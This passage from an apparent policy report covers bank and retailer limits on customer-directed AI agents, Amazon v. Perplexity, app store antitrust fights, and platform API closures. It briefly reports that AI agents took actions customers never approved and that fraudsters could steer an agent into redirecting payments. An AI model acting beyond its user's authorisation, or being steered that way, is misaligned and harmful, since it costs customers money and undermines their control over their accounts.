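Several of the largest American financial companies announced limits on agents within one week of October 2026. National Law Review's *Major Banks Move to Block or Limit Customer-Directed AI Agents* lists most of them. JPMorgan Chase said on 13 October that it would not let outside agents act inside customer accounts, and Citigroup and Schwab confirmed similar policies on 16 October. Between those dates, Bank of America said it was limiting access until it had worked out who is liable for a payment that an AI system authorises, according to The Paypers' *Citi and BofA restrict AI agent access to accounts*, which draws on the Financial Times.

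JPMorgan and Citigroup still let customers share account information through open banking providers, companies that pass data from banks to other apps with the customer's consent. Wells Fargo, by contrast, lets customers use agents at their own risk under terms that took effect on 24 November, and it treats every transaction an agent starts as one the customer authorised.

The security concern is serious because a bank cannot tell an agent from a customer when the agent logs in with the customer's password. The agent can then do everything the customer can, and the bank has no separate record of what it did. A fraudster who influences the agent could redirect a payment. Axios reported that agents had taken actions customers never approved, according to Hindustan Times' *Major US banks take steps after report claims unvetted AI agents*. But Morgan Stanley, which also blocks agents, said it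 had not seen any rogue ones on its platforms. Rick Wurster, Schwab's chief executive, said Schwab blocks tens of attempts each week, which he called "not many". The banks are acting mostly on what could happen as more customers adopt agents.

Banks would also lose money if agents worked perfectly, because an agent could move idle cash out of American checking accounts, which pay 0.1% on average, and into accounts that pay 3.3% to 5%. JPMorgan, Bank of America and Wells Fargo hold $1.6 trillion in deposits that pay no interest. The chief economist of the investment firm Apollo estimates that paying 3% on all of it would cost them $47 billion a year, close to half of their combined earnings. That is an extreme case, since many customers would never bother to move their money, but any extra interest the banks paid would go to their customers.

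PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* reports that JPMorgan is building its own tool for moving idle cash, Smart Cash, and that Schwab has launched an assistant called Charley. Wurster said that Schwab blocks outside agents because it wants "control over authentication and the experience". Authentication is a security matter, but a company that simply preferred customers to use its own assistant would also want control over the experience.

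A block can divide the builders themselves, because a company that has secured an approved connection has less reason to fight for those that haven't. In a similar fight in 2019, banks threatened to shut out financial apps that logged in with customers' passwords. Bloomberg's *JPMorgan's Clampdown on Data Puts Silicon Valley Apps on Alert* quotes an executive at Plaid, which gathers bank data for such apps, defending customers' right to share that data. Plaid is now one of the approved routes by which JPMorgan lets customers share their balances.

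The American consumer finance regulator's 2024 rule required banks to share customers' data with authorised companies without charge. A federal court blocked enforcement, and the regulator is now reconsidering who counts as authorised and whether banks may charge. If banks can charge, they will have a financial reason to let agents in through a channel they control.

### Business software and the customer's own data

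Makers of business software hold records that belong to their customers, which makes blocking access harder to justify. In May 2025 Salesforce, which owns the workplace messaging service Slack, changed the terms of Slack's API so that outside companies could no longer copy messages in bulk, store them long term, or use the data to train language models. The change affected companies such as Glean, whose product searches all of a business's workplace apps and relied on its own index of Slack messages. Salesforce said the change protected customers' data, and it offered outside developers a way to search Slack live instead.

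An index held by another company is one more place messages could leak from, so the security argument has some merit. But Salesforce sells AI agents and search tools that compete with Glean's. A business that wants Glean to index its messages can't authorize this alone, even though its employees wrote them.

Such a vendor has more to fear from its customers than Amazon does, because a business that pays for software may switch to a competitor. That threat restrains the vendor less when years of records are hard to move.

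### Amazon v. Perplexity

The most important court case about agent access began before Muse existed. The Assistant, the agent in Perplexity's Comet browser, can browse and buy on Amazon through a user's own account. Amazon demanded by letter that Perplexity stop, then sued on 4 November 2025. It accused Perplexity of breaking its terms and hiding that an agent was shopping. The company replied with a statement titled "Bullying is Not Innovation". Perplexity argues that the Assistant acts for the user and need not announce itself, and that Amazon prefers human shoppers because advertisements can sway them (Thubron, *Amazon warns Perplexity with cease-and-desist over AI shopping agent*).

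Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. On 9 March 2026 Judge Maxine Chesney granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies during a case. She found strong evidence that Perplexity had entered customers' accounts with their permission but without Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, suspended the order while it considered Perplexity's appeal, according to MediaPost's *News Industry At Odds With Free Speech Advocates Over Amazon's Perplexity Ban*.

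On 4 August the appeals court set the injunction aside. *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, by the law firm Cooley, explains that the case depended on who had "accessed" Amazon's computers. The Assistant sends screenshots of the user's browser to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions. Only the browser on the user's own computer exchanges data with Amazon. The court concluded that the user had accessed Amazon's computers with the help of a tool, and that Perplexity had not accessed them.

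Amazon argued that Perplexity played an active role, since its servers directed each step inside the customer's account. The judges answered that Perplexity did not enter Amazon's computers by receiving screenshots and sending instructions. They added that the Assistant itself could not have violated the CFAA, which applies to people and companies, not AI tools. By contrast, in an earlier case that Facebook won against Power Ventures, Power's own systems had sent messages directly on Facebook's platform.

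The law firm WSGR describes two further reasons. The CFAA is also a criminal law, so courts resolve its ambiguities in favour of the accused, and ordinary shoppers might have faced prosecution under Amazon's interpretation for letting an agent in. The judges also thought Amazon's theory was too far from the law's purpose of stopping hackers. They found Amazon's evidence of harm weak and its security concerns unconvincing.

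The ruling is narrow. The court left open claims based on contract and on civil wrongs such as interference with property. In comments added to McCarthy's *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (2026), Eric Goldman, who teaches internet law, points out that the court said in a footnote that Amazon may still regulate its customers' access through its terms of service. Amazon could therefore tell its customers not to use agents, and perhaps close the accounts of those who do.

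An agent that contacts a website directly from its developer's servers could still break the anti-hacking laws. Newer products such as Muse and Dots run on cloud computers, each with its own browser, so their developers may have less protection than Perplexity even though users still give the instructions. The Ninth Circuit did not decide that question.

Both Perplexity and Amazon attracted allies. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, filed a brief supporting Perplexity, joined by Firefox maker Mozilla and the AI research group EleutherAI (*Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation, Alliance for Responsible Data Collection*, 2026). The American Civil Liberties Union and Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute filed another, according to the institute's *Ninth Circuit Vacates Injunction Against Perplexity's AI Agents*. News/Media Alliance supported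 Amazon, as did Digital Content Next, whose member publishers reach 95% of Americans online, according to PPC Land's *Why major publishers are backing Amazon against Perplexity's AI spoofing* (2026).

Amazon's most surprising ally was the Software & Information Industry Association, a trade group of software companies. MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026) reports that the association backed Amazon's request for the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider the ruling, arguing that the judges had overlooked evidence of Perplexity's control over the Assistant. The association doesn't speak for every member, but it went to court in favour of keeping an agent out.

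The request failed on 10 September, according to Under30CEO's *Agentic Commerce Fight*. Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that relied more on contract law and accused Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. At a hearing on 20 November, the judge suggested that at least one claim, about Perplexity employees' conduct, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*). By 1 December, the judge had dismissed part of the complaint but allowed claims about the Assistant on iPhones and iPads to proceed (Eslinger, 2026, *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*).

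### Who should decide whether an agent gets in?

Service owners can fairly say that they bear the consequences when things go wrong. If an agent empties an account, the customer will call the bank, which didn't choose the agent and can't inspect it. Fraudsters can imitate legitimate agents, and heavy automated traffic costs money to serve. A website also needs to be able to block a program without first proving in court that it is hostile. From this point of view, a customer's consent isn't enough, because the customer can't accept risks on the service owner's behalf.

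These arguments are strongest where an agent can move money. The risk of a mistaken transfer is a reason to stop agents from making payments but a weak reason to stop them from reading a balance, and most of the banks limit agents in roughly this way. Wells Fargo's terms show that a bank can deal with its own liability without blocking agents, although they leave the customer to bear the loss.

The case for open access begins with the fact that people already use software to visit websites. Perplexity describes its agent as an extension of the person who instructs it. If a customer may compare prices by hand, it is hard to see why the shop should be able to forbid a tool that does it faster. EFF adds that large companies too often use the CFAA to intimidate newcomers, and that developers who are only building new tools for visiting websites regularly ask EFF about the legal risk.

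The other half of the argument is about competition. In *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens*, Marro and Torr (2025) point out that a dominant company has little reason to offer an open API, because its customers could leave more easily. Agents can use pages designed for people and translate between data formats, so a competitor could connect to the dominant company's service without its cooperation. Marro and Torr expect this to make exchanging data between services much cheaper and practically unavoidable, although they acknowledge that it creates new security risks.

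The events of 2026 support the first half of that prediction better than the second. Muse could shop on Amazon without a connector from Amazon, but Amazon blocked it 12 days after it launched. Agents have made it easy to connect to a service against its owner's wishes, but the owner can still make the connection unreliable.

One way to judge a block is to ask whether the company would admit an outside agent as safe as its own. Schwab's planned connections suggest that Schwab would, at least for reading accounts. Amazon has reasonably asked agents to identify themselves, but its spokesperson also said that agents must respect a company's decision "about whether or not to participate". That principle would allow Amazon to turn away an agent that met every safety condition.

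This makes service owners useful allies for a government that wants to confine agents, but only on some measures. Banks would have good reason to support a law that required agents to identify themselves and use approved connections, since they already want both. They would have much less reason to support a law that also stopped JPMorgan's cash-moving tool, and Amazon would probably not welcome a ban that covered Buy for Me. Neither company would gain from an independent body that could certify outside agents as safe, because a competitor's agent would be harder to refuse once it was certified.

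## What did app developers win in their fight with the app stores?

Since 2020 app developers have accused Apple of citing security to protect its income, much as Perplexity accuses Amazon of doing. Their campaign is a close precedent for a fight over agent access, because thousands of software companies depended on one gatekeeper and many of them wanted better terms. The developers have won lower fees and, in some places, rival app stores, but they have won much less against Apple's review of apps and its technical limits on what an app can reach inside a phone, which are the restrictions most like confinement.

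### One shop and one checkout

When the campaign began, iPhone owners could get apps only from Apple's App Store. Apple checked each app against its security, privacy and reliability standards before listing it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Appeals Court Holds That Apple’s “Walled Garden” Does Not Violate Federal Antitrust*. Developers who sold digital goods, such as subscriptions or game costumes, had to use Apple's payment system and give Apple up to 30% of the price. Apple's "anti-steering" rules also stopped them from pointing users to cheaper ways to pay.

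Apple defended itself in *Building a Trusted Ecosystem for Millions of Apps* (2021), a paper against sideloading, or installing apps from outside the official store. Apple argued that criminals would move to rival stores because those stores vet apps poorly. It said it can remove a malicious app from the App Store and block later variants for everyone. It argued that sideloading would also harm people who never wanted it, because an employer or school might require an app available only outside the App Store. Apple added that Android phones, which allow sideloading, had 15 to 47 times as many malware infections as iPhones.

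That comparison covers two whole operating systems, so it can't show how much of the gap comes from sideloading. Apple's *App security overview* says Mac owners can also install software from the internet, as long as Apple has first scanned it for known malware. Gizmodo's *Apple’s Quietly Funding an ‘Astroturf Lobbying Group’ Claiming to Represent App Developers* quotes an interview in which the security expert Bruce Schneier called the security argument "a giant red herring" meant to protect a monopoly.

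The judge who heard the evidence was more sympathetic to Apple's security argument. In a passage that the Apple news site MacStories reproduces, she wrote that there was "little dispute" that completely unrestricted sideloading would increase malware infections. She found that a single store improves security in a "narrow" sense, mainly by making it harder to trick people into installing something harmful. Her finding supports having someone check apps more than it supports the commission, although Apple says the commission helps to pay for the checks.

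### Epic loses on the store and wins on payment links

On 13 August 2020, Epic Games switched on its own cheaper payment option in its game Fortnite. Apple removed the game within hours and Epic sued the same day, according to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell. Epic also sued Google.

Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers ruled for Apple on nine of Epic's ten claims in September 2021, according to The News International's *Apple vs Epic*. Epic had to show that a less restrictive arrangement would achieve Apple's legitimate aims equally well, and it failed. The Ninth Circuit upheld that result in April 2023. The majority reasoned that people who value security can buy an iPhone and pay slightly more for apps, as MediaPost's *Apple Mostly Defeats Epic In Battle Over App Store Policies* reports. EFF (2022) had urged the court to disregard Apple's general appeals to security.

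Epic won only its claim against Apple's anti-steering rules, which the judge found to be unfair competition under California law. She ordered Apple to let developers direct users to other ways to pay. Apple allowed the links but charged a commission of up to 27% on anything a user bought within seven days of following one. On a $10 purchase, a developer paying the full rate would owe Apple $3.00 for a sale inside the app or $2.70 for a sale through a link. Processing the payment independently cost more than the 30 cents saved, and the courts cited evidence that Apple knew this.

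Apple also made users pass through a warning screen on which it disclaimed responsibility for the privacy and security of the outside purchase. Infobae's *32 estados de EE. UU. y Washington D. C. respaldaron a Epic* (2026) reports that Apple's internal documents show the screen was meant to scare users. Judge Gonzalez Rogers had accepted Apple's security argument for a single store, but in April 2025 she held Apple in contempt of court for how it protected its commission and barred it from charging for the links at all.

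Apple has collected nothing on such links in the United States since then, according to MacRumors' *Apple Asks Supreme Court to Review App Store Contempt Ruling* (2026). That may change, because in December 2025 the Ninth Circuit upheld the contempt finding but ruled that Apple could seek a reasonable fee. The lower court would set the size of any fee. The Supreme Court will hear Apple's appeal on 11 January 2027 and consider whether a company can be in contempt for breaking the "spirit" of an order that never mentioned commissions.

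### Google loses to a jury

Google had a more open system than Apple but lost more heavily. Android users could already install other app stores, but in 2023 a jury found that Google had an illegal monopoly. *Google and Epic Cancel Settlement, Third-Party App Stores* (Tsai, 2026) quotes Ars Technica's explanation that Google had discouraged phone makers from promoting rival stores and tried to hide it.

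In October 2024 Judge James Donato ordered Google to carry rival stores in Google Play and give them access to its catalogue of apps. Google began doing so on 22 July 2026, almost six years after Epic sued. A rival store must pay $5,000 a year for security and policy reviews and keep attempted malware installations below 1%, according to PocketGamer.biz's *Google and Epic withdraw settlement as Play Store overhaul moves ahead*. Google still collects its fee on purchases in apps that a rival store took from the Google Play catalogue.

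Three weeks after the launch, Donato found that Google was making the rival stores needlessly hard to install. He gave the company a week to remove the extra taps and warning screens (Stanciuc, 2026, *Judge orders Google to make rival app stores easy to install*). Both court cases therefore led to a second dispute, about compliance. A company that runs a platform has many ways to discourage people from using an option it must offer, and a court may take months or years to deal with each one.

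### Laws in Seoul and Brussels, bills in Washington

South Korea passed a law in 2021 that stopped the large app stores from forcing developers to use their payment systems. Google's newest package of lower fees and wider payment options is due to reach the country by the end of 2026, according to Help Net Security's *Google changes Play Store policies after settling Epic Games dispute* (2026).

Epic's allies in the Coalition for App Fairness, founded in 2020, include Spotify and Match Group, the owner of Tinder. In the United States, Epic backed the Open App Markets Act, which would have opened Apple's and Google's stores to outside payment systems, but the bill never reached a floor vote. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, a broader bill against large platforms favouring their own products, also failed to reach a floor vote in 2022. Its sponsors reintroduced it in June 2026.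 In July, a House subcommittee held a hearing on a third bill, the App Store Freedom Act, which would require Apple to let users install apps from outside its store.

The European Union has gone furthest. Its Digital Markets Act (DMA) imposes special duties on the largest platforms, called gatekeepers, and the European Commission designated Apple as one in September 2023. Four months later, Apple announced that it would allow rival app stores and payment systems in the EU. It would also charge €0.50 a year for each installation above 1 million, according to Xinhua's *Apple makes further concessions as EU's Digital Markets Act gains traction* (2026). A developer whose app had 3 million installations there could owe €1 million even if the app earned nothing, so leaving the App Store was financially risky for developers of popular free apps.

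In April 2025 the Commission fined Apple €500 million for restricting developers who wanted to tell users about cheaper offers elsewhere. It said developers should be able to do this free of charge, according to Avcioglu (2026), in *Apple revamps EU App Store fees to resolve regulatory dispute*. Yet the terms that Apple (2026) introduced on 1 October still include a charge. On a €10 sale at the standard rates, Apple now takes:

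- €2.60 if the customer uses Apple's payment system;
- €2.00 if the developer uses another payment system inside the app;
- €1.50 if a link in the app takes the customer to a website;
- €0.50 if the app came from outside the App Store.

The Commission welcomed these terms. The Coalition for App Fairness' *Open Letter* (2026), which 17 other organisations joined, called on the Commission to consult the affected companies before deciding. The coalition's complaint is reasonable, since 15% is hard to reconcile with "free of charge". Still, the developers got rival stores on the iPhone through the DMA, which they had failed to win in an American court.

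Apple defended its rules on security grounds throughout, and Google also stressed security when it changed its own. The main contests compare as follows:

| Contest | Who pressed it | Forum | Position in early December 2026 | Time to a main gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic v. Apple | Epic, later with briefs from Spotify, Match Group, Microsoft and 32 states | US courts | Payment links free of commission for now, no rival stores | 4 years 8 months |
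| Epic v. Google | Epic | US courts | Rival stores inside Google Play | 5 years 11 months |
| Digital Markets Act | European Commission, with pressure from the Coalition for App Fairness | EU regulator | Rival stores and outside payments, both with commissions | 4 months from Apple's designation to its first announcement |
| US app store bills | Epic and other developers | Congress | No law | None since 2021 |

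### The limits that survived

iPhone apps from rival stores in the EU still need Apple's approval. Apple's *Changes for apps in the European Union* describes notarization, a basic review that combines automated and human checks and applies to every app, wherever it is sold. Apple looks for malware, fraud and serious faults, but doesn't apply its own store's content and commercial rules. It can also withdraw its approval later. According to iDrop News' *Think EU App Stores Break Apple’s Control?*, Apple did this to iTorrent, a file-sharing app, and users of the rival store AltStore PAL could no longer install it.

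Besides reviewing apps, Apple confines each one to a sandbox, a technical limit that keeps it away from other apps' files and from the operating system. An app that needs anything more must use a service that Apple provides, according to Apple's *Security of runtime process in iOS, iPadOS, and visionOS*. To access personal data and certain features, an app needs an entitlement, a permission digitally signed into the app so that nobody can alter it afterwards.

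These limits already apply to AI products. An AI assistant on an iPhone can't open another app's stored messages unless Apple offers a way to do it, even if the assistant comes from a different store. Jacobs reports in *California bill targeting Big Tech self-preferencing gains industry support* that early in 2026 Apple held up updates to Replit and Vibecode, two apps that write software from a user's description. Apple cited its rule against apps that run code to change what they or other apps do. Notarization includes a similar ban on downloading executable code, so moving to a rival store in Europe might not have helped.

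Epic challenged Apple's control over distribution, payments and what developers could tell their customers, according to the summary of the Ninth Circuit's *Epic Games, Inc. v. Apple, Inc* (2023). Epic could get everything it wanted with the sandbox in place, because a game doesn't need to read anyone's email. That doesn't mean software companies readily accept confinement. An AI agent is useful because it can act in other software, so its maker would have much more reason to object to the sandbox.

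The commission was also a hold-up problem rather than a ban, so the campaign is better evidence of how developers fight over terms than of how they would react to a safety rule that ended their product.

Some of the developers' allies also want outside apps to have more access to the phone itself. The App Store Freedom Act would give outside developers the same access to a phone's features as Apple and Google give their own apps, according to Reason's *The 'App Store Freedom Act' Would Be Bad for Freedom* (2026). The DMA also has rules on sharing features, and Apple said in June 2026 that it could not launch its new Siri AI in the EU with its next iPhone software because it and the Commission had failed to agree on them. Apple argues that such mandates would give sensitive data to any company that asks. The sponsors of the American Innovation and Choice Online Act reply that their bill lets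 platforms protect privacy and security, as MacRumors' *Apple Criticizes U.S. Antitrust Bill That Targets the App Store* (2026) reports. Competition laws that require this kind of access could conflict with a government's own efforts to limit AI agents.

### Who paid, and who appeared in public

Most developers had too little at stake to sue. Reason, a magazine that opposes the App Store Freedom Act, reports that large developers pay the vast majority of app store commissions and that 99% of Google's developers qualify for a rate of 15% or less. A small company with $100,000 in annual sales would pay $15,000 a year at that rate, which would cover little of the cost of a six-year lawsuit. Epic had enough at stake to sue alone, and it accepted a heavy loss to do so. According to Thubron in *Apple's fight with Epic over App Store fees reaches the Supreme Court*, Fortnite was missing from the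 American App Store for nearly five years.

Epic overcame the free-rider problem as Olson's theory suggests, by being big enough to pay for the case on everyone's behalf. Apple complained that the court order covered millions of developers who had never joined the case, and named Microsoft and Spotify as examples. The Supreme Court declined to consider this complaint. In November 2026, Microsoft, Spotify and Match Group filed a brief supporting Epic, at a small fraction of what the case must have cost Epic.

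The developers who relied on Epic had no say when it negotiated. In November 2025 Epic and Google proposed to replace Donato's order with a programme that would make rival stores easier to install but would not put them inside Google Play. The proposal had the advantage of applying worldwide until 2032, whereas the order covered only the United States for three years, according to *Google and Epic Games reach settlement in long-running Play Store antitrust case* (Thubron). But Epic and Google had also agreed on an $800 million business partnership, according to *Android’s biggest store-within-a-store shakeup starts next week* (Siddiqui, 2026).

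Nancy Rose, an economist advising the court, doubted that Epic and Google's proposed changes to the injunction would let rival stores catch up with Google Play in reasonable time. MacRumors' *Google and Epic Abandon Injunction Modification Request* (2026) reports that the companies withdrew the proposal in July 2026, once it was clear that the judge was unlikely to approve it. American developers kept the stronger remedy because of the judge's doubts, even though Epic, which had won it, had been willing to give it up.

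Small developers were more visible in the public argument, on both sides. The Coalition for App Fairness has advertised the support of thousands of small European businesses. ACT | The App Association, a trade group that says it represents more than 5,000 app makers and device companies, supported Apple's position. ACT, which has since made a filing on AI agents, opposed the Open App Markets Act on privacy grounds, as Apple did. Epic's chief executive, Tim Sweeney, accused it of using small developers as "human shields", according to Game World Observer.

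In 2022 Bloomberg reported that the vast majority of ACT's funding came from Apple. Four former ACT employees told Bloomberg that Apple played a dominant role in shaping the group's positions (*Apple flexes muscle as quiet power behind app developer group*, reprinted in The Star, 2022). ACT confirmed to Gizmodo that Apple supplied more than half of its estimated $9 million in sponsorship revenue in 2020, but would not give the exact share. It said Apple was a sponsor, not a member, and that its members had set its agenda since 1998. Its executives told Bloomberg that they considered Apple's views but took no direction from the company.

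ACT itself confirms that Apple supplied over half of its money, but only for sponsorship and only for one year. The claim that Apple controlled ACT's positions depends on anonymous former employees.

Small developers can have their own reasons to side with Apple. Adri Ofman, chief operating officer of the animation app FlipaClip, told congressional offices that small teams would struggle to build and test their apps for several stores, according to EIN Presswire's *Adri Ofman Speaks With Lawmakers on Capitol Hill*. Ofman is on the board of the Developers Alliance, which one of ACT's critics also calls a front for large technology companies. But supporting several stores does take extra work, and a developer who already pays the lower commission has less to gain from additional stores than Epic does.

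## What happened to developers when platforms closed their APIs?

Epic was able to stay out of the American App Store for nearly five years. A developer whose product runs on another company's data usually can't wait that long, because the product stops working as soon as the API closes. Twitter, Facebook and Reddit each closed an API, or put a high price on it, after thousands of developers had built on it, and all three kept their restrictions despite protests. Anthropic backed away from part of a similar change in 2026, when its customers could easily switch to OpenAI. Companies that use American bank data could invoke a federal law, and they have kept their access but now pay for it.

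### Twitter limits outside apps, then bans them

In its early years Twitter let outside developers build apps for reading and posting tweets, and many people preferred these to Twitter's own. In August 2012 it announced that new apps of this kind would need its permission to serve more than 100,000 users. Apps already above that limit could grow to twice their current size. Twitter said it wanted tweets to look the same everywhere. It was also building an advertising business, which worked best if people used its own apps.

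Each new user counted against Twitter's cap on an app's users, which gave developers a reason to charge more. Tapbots charged $20 for the Mac version of its app, Tweetbot, partly because it could sell only a limited number of copies. Falcon Pro, an Android app, reached its limit in early 2013, and its developer raised the price to about $132 to discourage new buyers. Other developers hoped to replace Twitter. App.net, a paid social network that promised to treat developers better, raised more than $500,000 from supporters in the summer of 2012. It never attracted enough users and closed in 2017.

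On 12 January 2023, a few months after Elon Musk bought Twitter, Tweetbot and several other third-party Twitter apps stopped working without warning. Five days later, Twitter said it was enforcing long-standing rules, but it did not add an explicit ban on substitutes for its own apps to its developer agreement until 19 January. Tweetbot's maker, Tapbots, and the maker of Twitterrific, another of the apps, owed refunds to their subscribers and asked them to decline the money.

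Twitter then ended most free use of its API. From March 2023, a free account could do little except post, and basic access cost $100 a month. Public agencies that posted automatic alerts fared better than the app makers. New York's transport authority stopped posting service alerts on Twitter in April, and within days the company restored free access for public services.

### Facebook withdraws friends' data

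Facebook had a stronger justification, because its API had let apps collect information about a user's friends, even friends who had never heard of the app. On 30 April 2014 the company announced that new apps could no longer do this, and it gave existing apps a year to adapt.

Six4Three, a small developer, invested $250,000 in an app that searched friends' photos for people in swimwear. It sued Facebook in 2015, arguing that Facebook had attracted developers by offering access to data and then cut it off. The complaint describes a real financial loss, but the people in the photos had never agreed to the search.

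Facebook gave about 60 larger companies, including Nike and AOL, extra months to comply. Internal emails that the British Parliament published in 2018 show that Facebook also made special arrangements with firms such as Netflix, Airbnb and Lyft. Facebook said these arrangements covered only lists of friends, not the friends' private information.

The one-year grace period for existing apps did serious damage. Because his app predated the change, the academic Aleksandr Kogan could still use a personality quiz to collect data on quiz-takers' friends in the summer of 2014. About 270,000 people took the quiz, and Facebook later estimated that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million people as a result.

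After the press exposed the Cambridge Analytica scandal in March 2018, Facebook restricted developers' access much faster than before. On 4 April it limited what apps could read about events, groups and pages, and closed much of Instagram's older API. Some Tinder users could no longer log in. Academics who had used the APIs for research objected, but they didn't regain access. In *After the 'APIcalypse'* (2019), Axel Bruns suspects that the platforms used the scandal to frustrate independent scrutiny. He may be right, but the scandal also gave Facebook a public justification for the limits, which few developers could rebut.

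### Reddit sets a price

In April 2023 Reddit announced that it would charge for heavy use of its API. Steve Huffman, its chief executive, objected to AI companies training models on Reddit's discussions for nothing, but the charge also applied to apps that people used to read the site. Christian Selig, who made the popular iPhone app Apollo, learned the price at the end of May. Reddit wanted $12,000 for every 50 million requests, and Apollo had made 7 billion in the previous month:

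7 billion ÷ 50 million × $12,000 = $1.68 million a month, or about $20 million a year

For an average user this came to $2.50 a month, more than twice what an Apollo subscription cost. Selig could have raised the price, but many customers had already paid for a year, and the charges would begin in 30 days. Apollo closed on 30 June.

Reddit depends on unpaid moderators to run its discussion boards, called subreddits. From 12 June, moderators closed or restricted more than 8,000 subreddits, most for two days. Huffman told staff that the protest would pass. When some subreddits stayed closed, Reddit warned their moderators that it could replace them, and most of those subreddits reopened.

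Before the protest began, Reddit had exempted most moderation tools and some non-commercial apps that help blind people use the site. The exemptions protected Reddit's supply of free labour from moderators and spared it an embarrassing dispute over disability. Reddit did not exempt commercial apps, but a few, including Relay and Narwhal, survived by charging a subscription.

### Anthropic takes outside agents off its subscriptions

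OpenClaw is a free, open-source program that runs an AI agent continuously and connects it to messaging apps, calendars and other services. Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, released it in November 2025 as a side project. It does not include a model, so many users connected it to their Claude subscriptions, which cost up to $200 a month, instead of paying for each request through Anthropic's API.

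From 4 April 2026, Claude subscriptions no longer covered use through OpenClaw. Boris Cherny, the head of Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, said the company had limited computing capacity and was prioritizing customers of its own products and API, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic cuts Claude subscribers off from OpenClaw in cost crackdown* (2026). An agent can use more computing capacity than a person chatting because it can send requests all day without pausing.

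The Next Web estimates that running one OpenClaw agent for a full day costs $1,000 to $5,000 in API charges. Journalists spent $109.55 in a day in a test reported in heise online's *Anthropic is removing OpenClaw from its Claude subscriptions*. Even at that lower rate, a month would cost about $3,300, or 16 times the $200 subscription, which supports Anthropic's capacity argument, at least for heavy users.

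Anthropic still let subscribers use OpenClaw if they bought extra usage, at up to 30% off when they paid in advance, or paid standard API prices. The Decoder's *Anthropic cuts off third-party tools like OpenClaw for Claude subscribers* (2026) reports that Anthropic also gave them a one-time credit worth a month's subscription and offered refunds. Some users still expected to pay 10 to 50 times as much as before.

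Steinberger, who had joined OpenAI in February, accused Anthropic of copying OpenClaw's popular features and then locking out open-source software. He and the investor Dave Morin asked Anthropic to reconsider and got a one-week delay. The timing somewhat supports his suspicion. But Cherny contributed improvements that made OpenClaw cheaper to run through the API, which would be odd if the only aim was to destroy it.

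Developers also complained that they couldn't tell what the rules were. Steinberger wrote on the forum Hacker News that he had built on Cherny's public assurance that OpenClaw could work through Claude Code, and had turned off features that used too much capacity. Anthropic's filters still blocked parts of it. This resembles hold-up, since the terms got worse after he had done the work. Others in the discussion defended Anthropic, saying that nobody had sold them the right to reuse a subscription login in another program.

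In May Anthropic announced that it would let subscribers use outside agents again, which VentureBeat's *Anthropic reinstates OpenClaw and third-party agent usage on Claude subscriptions* (2026) called a major reversal. But from 15 June those agents would draw on a separate monthly credit. Zed, which makes a code editor that can run Claude Code, told its users that the credit would be $20 on the cheapest paid plan and $200 on the most expensive individual one. Once the credit ran out, they would pay API prices. The change would also have ended subscribers' remaining workaround, which was to run OpenClaw through Claude Code.

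Many subscribers were furious, and some said they were moving to Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. OpenAI offered new business customers two free months of it, according to Axios' *Anthropic tightens Claude limits and OpenAI courts defectors* (2026). Just before the deadline, Anthropic paused the change, saying it wanted a plan that better matched how people used its products. The Decoder's *Anthropic backs off unpopular billing overhaul as price war with OpenAI looms* (2026) suggests that Anthropic was worried about OpenAI's prices and its own upcoming stock-market listing. That is plausible, though complaints alone don't always change a company's plans. *Anthropic Hits Pause on Claude Agent SDK Billing Change for Now* points out that GitHub introduced usage-based billing for its coding assistant, Copilot, in the same month and kept it despite similar protests.

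The pause was still in place in October, when Anthropic added monthly API credits to three of its plans, according to *Use the Claude Agent SDK with your Claude plan* (2026). Anthropic's terms remain stricter for companies than for individuals. Under its *Legal and compliance*, developers may not offer a Claude login in their own apps or run their products on customers' subscriptions. A person may use a Claude plan to run Claude Code inside another company's product, but a company that sells its own agent generally has to use the API.

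This dispute was about model access and cost. Anthropic did not limit which calendars or messages OpenClaw could reach, and users could keep all their connections by paying more or choosing another model. Buying an API key would not get an agent's owner around a ban like the one heise online mentions, in which Chinese authorities had recently barred AI agents from office computers because of security risks.

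In June 2025, Anthropic had also withdrawn most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude, with less than five days' notice. OpenAI was reportedly about to buy Windsurf, a programming tool, and Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI. Windsurf regained access in July, after OpenAI's deal collapsed and a different company agreed to buy Windsurf.

### Why did the developers mostly lose?

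Most developers had no legal right to the access they lost. An American company may generally refuse to deal with its competitors, and in 2021 a federal judge rejected the Federal Trade Commission's claim that Facebook broke the law by withholding its API from competing apps. Developers' contracts rarely protected them either, because most contracts let the platform change its terms.

The protesters also depended on Reddit. Moderators could close a subreddit only with controls that Reddit gave them, and Reddit could give those controls to someone else. Selig needed Reddit's data to keep Apollo running, and he had nothing to withhold that Reddit needed as badly.

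J. Nathan Matias's *Going Dark* (2016) examines an earlier Reddit blackout, in July 2015, when moderators of 2,278 subreddits shut their pages and persuaded the company to negotiate. Matias found that ties among moderators helped to explain who joined. Scattered software companies may lack such ties. The 2023 protest involved more than three times as many subreddits but achieved less. Moderators in 2015 had mainly wanted better tools and communication, which were cheap for Reddit to promise, whereas those in 2023 wanted it to give up income while it was preparing to sell shares to the public.

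Most users stayed, too. The analytics firm Similarweb estimated that daily visits to Reddit fell by only about 7% during the blackout. By the last quarter of 2023, Reddit had 73.1 million daily users, 27% more than a year earlier. Some people surely left when Apollo shut down, but too few to hurt the company. A different app couldn't supply the Reddit discussions that users wanted to read.

The developers with the most influence often had the best alternatives. The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that customers who care most about quality may be the first to leave, which deprives those who stay of their most effective advocates. Tapbots gave up on Twitter and built an app for Mastodon, a competing network. Facebook's larger partners got extensions or special terms, so they had little reason to fight for firms like Six4Three.

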